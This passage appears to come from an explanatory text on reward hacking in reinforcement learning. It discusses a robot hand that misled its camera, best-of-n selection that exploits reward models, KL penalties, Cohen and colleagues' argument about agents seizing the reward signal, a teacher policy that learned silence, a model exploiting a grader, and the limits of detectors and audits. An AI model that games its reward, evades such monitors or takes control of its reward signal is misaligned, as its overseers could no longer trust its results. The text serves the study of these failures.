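A side camera could provide the missing information. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* describes a later robot hand that used three cameras to estimate an object's position and orientation, although the cameras were meant to let the hand manipulate ordinary objects, not to prevent cheating.

Extra sensors can also make a density filter useful again. A front view that shows a grasp and a side view that shows a gap may each be common, but the combination should be rare if the reference data contain few fake grasps. The generative model has to score both images together to detect the mismatch.

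Unlike a belief model, a sensor requires no theory of how people interpret what they see. But it can only distinguish states that differ in what it measures, and the robot may find a position that looks misleading from both cameras. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise in which people judge some behaviour from full observations, which take more resources to collect, and the rest from partial ones. They also suggest letting people question the policy about what happened, but nobody has a reliable way to extract the information a model has.

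### Selecting from ordinary answers

Optimisation can exploit a reward model without leaving the reference distribution, even when the observation shows everything relevant. Best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, can do this. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that, if no two answers have the same reward, the probability of returning answer y is

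F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

F(y) is the probability that one ordinary answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is p(y), the ordinary probability of y. The standard factorisation

aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹)

has n terms in the second bracket, each at most 1 here. The probability of returning y is therefore at most n × p(y).

Summing this over all the answers a detector flags shows that if it flags a share α of ordinary answers, it flags a share of at most nα of the selected ones, which is 16% for n = 16 and α = 1%. The exact maximum is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%, because the system can return a flagged answer only if at least one of the 16 is flagged. The detector reaches this maximum only if the reward model prefers every flagged answer to every unflagged one.

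The table shows this maximum for several values of n. It also shows how often the system would return an answer with a particular flaw if one in 1,000 ordinary answers has the flaw and the reward model rates answers with the flaw above all others.

| n | Most that a 1% detector can flag | Selected answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 6.2% |
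| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% |

The detector may flag none of the flawed answers, because the limit says nothing about which answers it flags.

Selection often helps up to a point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which true reward rises with stronger selection and then falls. This happens in the earlier one-dimensional example, where a single draw from the bell curve has an average true reward of −0.25. Keeping the largest of 16 draws raises the average to 0.91, but keeping the largest of 1,000 gives only 0.58. A filter that flags 1% of ordinary draws would flag about 8% of the values selected from 16 and over 99% of those selected from 1,000.

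### Testing answers in batches

Selection is easier to detect across several answers than from one. An answer's rank is the share of ordinary answers to the same prompt that score no higher. The ranks of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n ordinary answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n uⁿ⁻¹.

The KL divergence of the selected answers from ordinary ones is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) over selected answers, or

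log n + (n − 1) × average of log u.

Integrating n uⁿ⁻¹ log u from 0 to 1 gives an average of −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.84 nats for n = 16.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when answers can repeat. If a model has two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is accurate for long texts because they rarely repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.0005.

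When the formula is accurate, each selected answer adds 1.84 nats of evidence, on average, that selection took place. The most powerful test sums −log u over a batch and raises an alarm if the total is unusually small. The table shows how often this test detects best-of-16 selection when its false-alarm rate is 1% per batch.

| Answers in the batch | Selection detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 69% |
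| 3 | 97% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

This test needs the reward model's scores and many ordinary answers to each prompt to calculate the ranks. A batch test based only on how likely the text is could be much weaker. An alarm shows only that something favoured answers with high predicted reward. It would also go off if the reward model were perfect, so the test cannot distinguish exploitation from improvement.

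### Staying close to an imitator

RL training often uses a KL penalty to keep a policy close to a model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the policy may still behave very differently from the people the model imitates. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

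The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any explanation of how people behave. There is a variant in which they behave the same way until some event E, then switch to collecting as much reward as possible.
2. If E has never happened, the training data cannot distinguish the variant from the original.
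3. If the variant's program is Δ bits longer, the imitator gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
4. A policy that follows the variant after E therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

If Δ is 20, the total divergence is at most about 14 nats, however long the agent runs afterwards. More training data helps only by increasing the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They worry about cases where nearly all the ways to get maximum reward, such as taking control of the reward signal, are harmful.

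They also trained a policy based on Mixtral, an openly available language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reward was how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. A hard limit kept the policy's total divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%.

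A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a policy turn an event with a probability of about one in 22,000 into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. The imitator probably overestimated how often people do this, and the policy exploited the error. Over a 256-token conversation, 10 nats averages only 0.04 per token, so a small average divergence per token can allow a large change in behaviour.

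The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the researchers did not show that high-reward behaviour is simple in general. The theorem also concerns an imitator that nobody could build. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training methods omit the penalty.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen et al., 2021) proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible explanation of a person's behavior. If three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. When the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that it asks the person for help. If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this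 imitator stays at least as close to the person. The paper shows that requests for help become rare over time, but no practical version of the imitator exists yet.

Readers of a summary by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how much the approach would restrict an agent. One argued that past behaviour is probably a reliable guide wherever past rewards are. Another replied that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when the steps towards it are unlike anything they would do. Another suggestion was to check whether behaviour looks normal in a high-level summary as well as token by token. This might catch the silent teacher, because "the teacher ignored the student throughout" is an unusual summary even though each additional silence is predictable.

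### Rejecting good ideas

Good solutions can be as unfamiliar as exploits. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which helped it win. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, this move had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, and so did the winning move 78 that Lee played two games later. A filter that rejected moves with a probability below one in 1,000 would have blocked both.

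BSPO's cutoff for language-model tokens is also one in 10,000, so a choice this rare would be right at the threshold. Under a KL limit, making such a move certain uses log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, which is almost all of the 10 nats allowed for Cohen and colleagues' policy. The limit restricts a brilliant move and a damaging one equally if they have the same probability.

Training results show a similar trade-off. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how fine-tuned behaviour carries over to new prompts, trained a small model on programming problems with an exploitable grader. Without a KL penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under the training prompt. The study reports that a stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but largely by preventing useful change, with accuracy staying within 3 percentage points of the untrained level.

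The rules of Go determine who won, which makes the final reward reliable. A learned reward model usually can't be checked against rules like these, so the system needs another way to find out whether an unfamiliar result is good.

### Deferring to people

A person could judge the flagged observations instead of having them rejected automatically. This could preserve good ideas, but only if the person recognises them. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake. Its value became clear about a hundred moves later. A supervisor who had to approve each move might have vetoed it.

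Deferral also takes time. If a detector flagged 1% of the 50 million steps in an Atari training run and a person spent ten seconds on each, the reviews would take about 1,400 hours. Reviewing only a sample would be faster but leave the other cases unresolved. Leike and colleagues suggest that agents could instead act cautiously when uncertain, although this gives up some good but unfamiliar options.

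In the robot-hand case, deferral fails for a different reason. The detector may never raise an alarm, and even if it does, a reviewer who sees the same image may give it the same wrong label. Reviewers need extra information, such as another camera view or the full record of an agent's commands. For tasks too complex for people to check, Leike and colleagues propose that agents trained on simpler tasks help with the evaluation, but they don't settle whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate.

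### Retraining the models

Developers can add the reviewed cases to the reward model's training data and refit the detector. A good new solution then becomes familiar and earns an appropriate reward, so the system no longer has to reject it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which suggests that continued labelling can be practical.

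Retraining can also make the reward model more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar answers. A policy trained on this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas a policy trained on the original model needed the penalty. Dropping the penalty could give the policy more freedom to find good new behaviour, provided the reward model has learned which unfamiliar answers deserve low scores.

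Each round of retraining requires new labels, a new detector threshold and more tests, and the policy may find a new exploit in the meantime. Wrong labels are a greater danger because they train the reward model to assign high reward to an exploit and the detector to classify it as normal.

Developers can reduce this danger by auditing some episodes at random, whether or not the detector raised an alarm, and giving the auditors more information than the reward model receives. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes and auditors always recognise it, checking 300 episodes has a 95% chance of finding at least one case. For an exploit that occurs in one episode in 10,000, the same chance would require about 30,000 checks.
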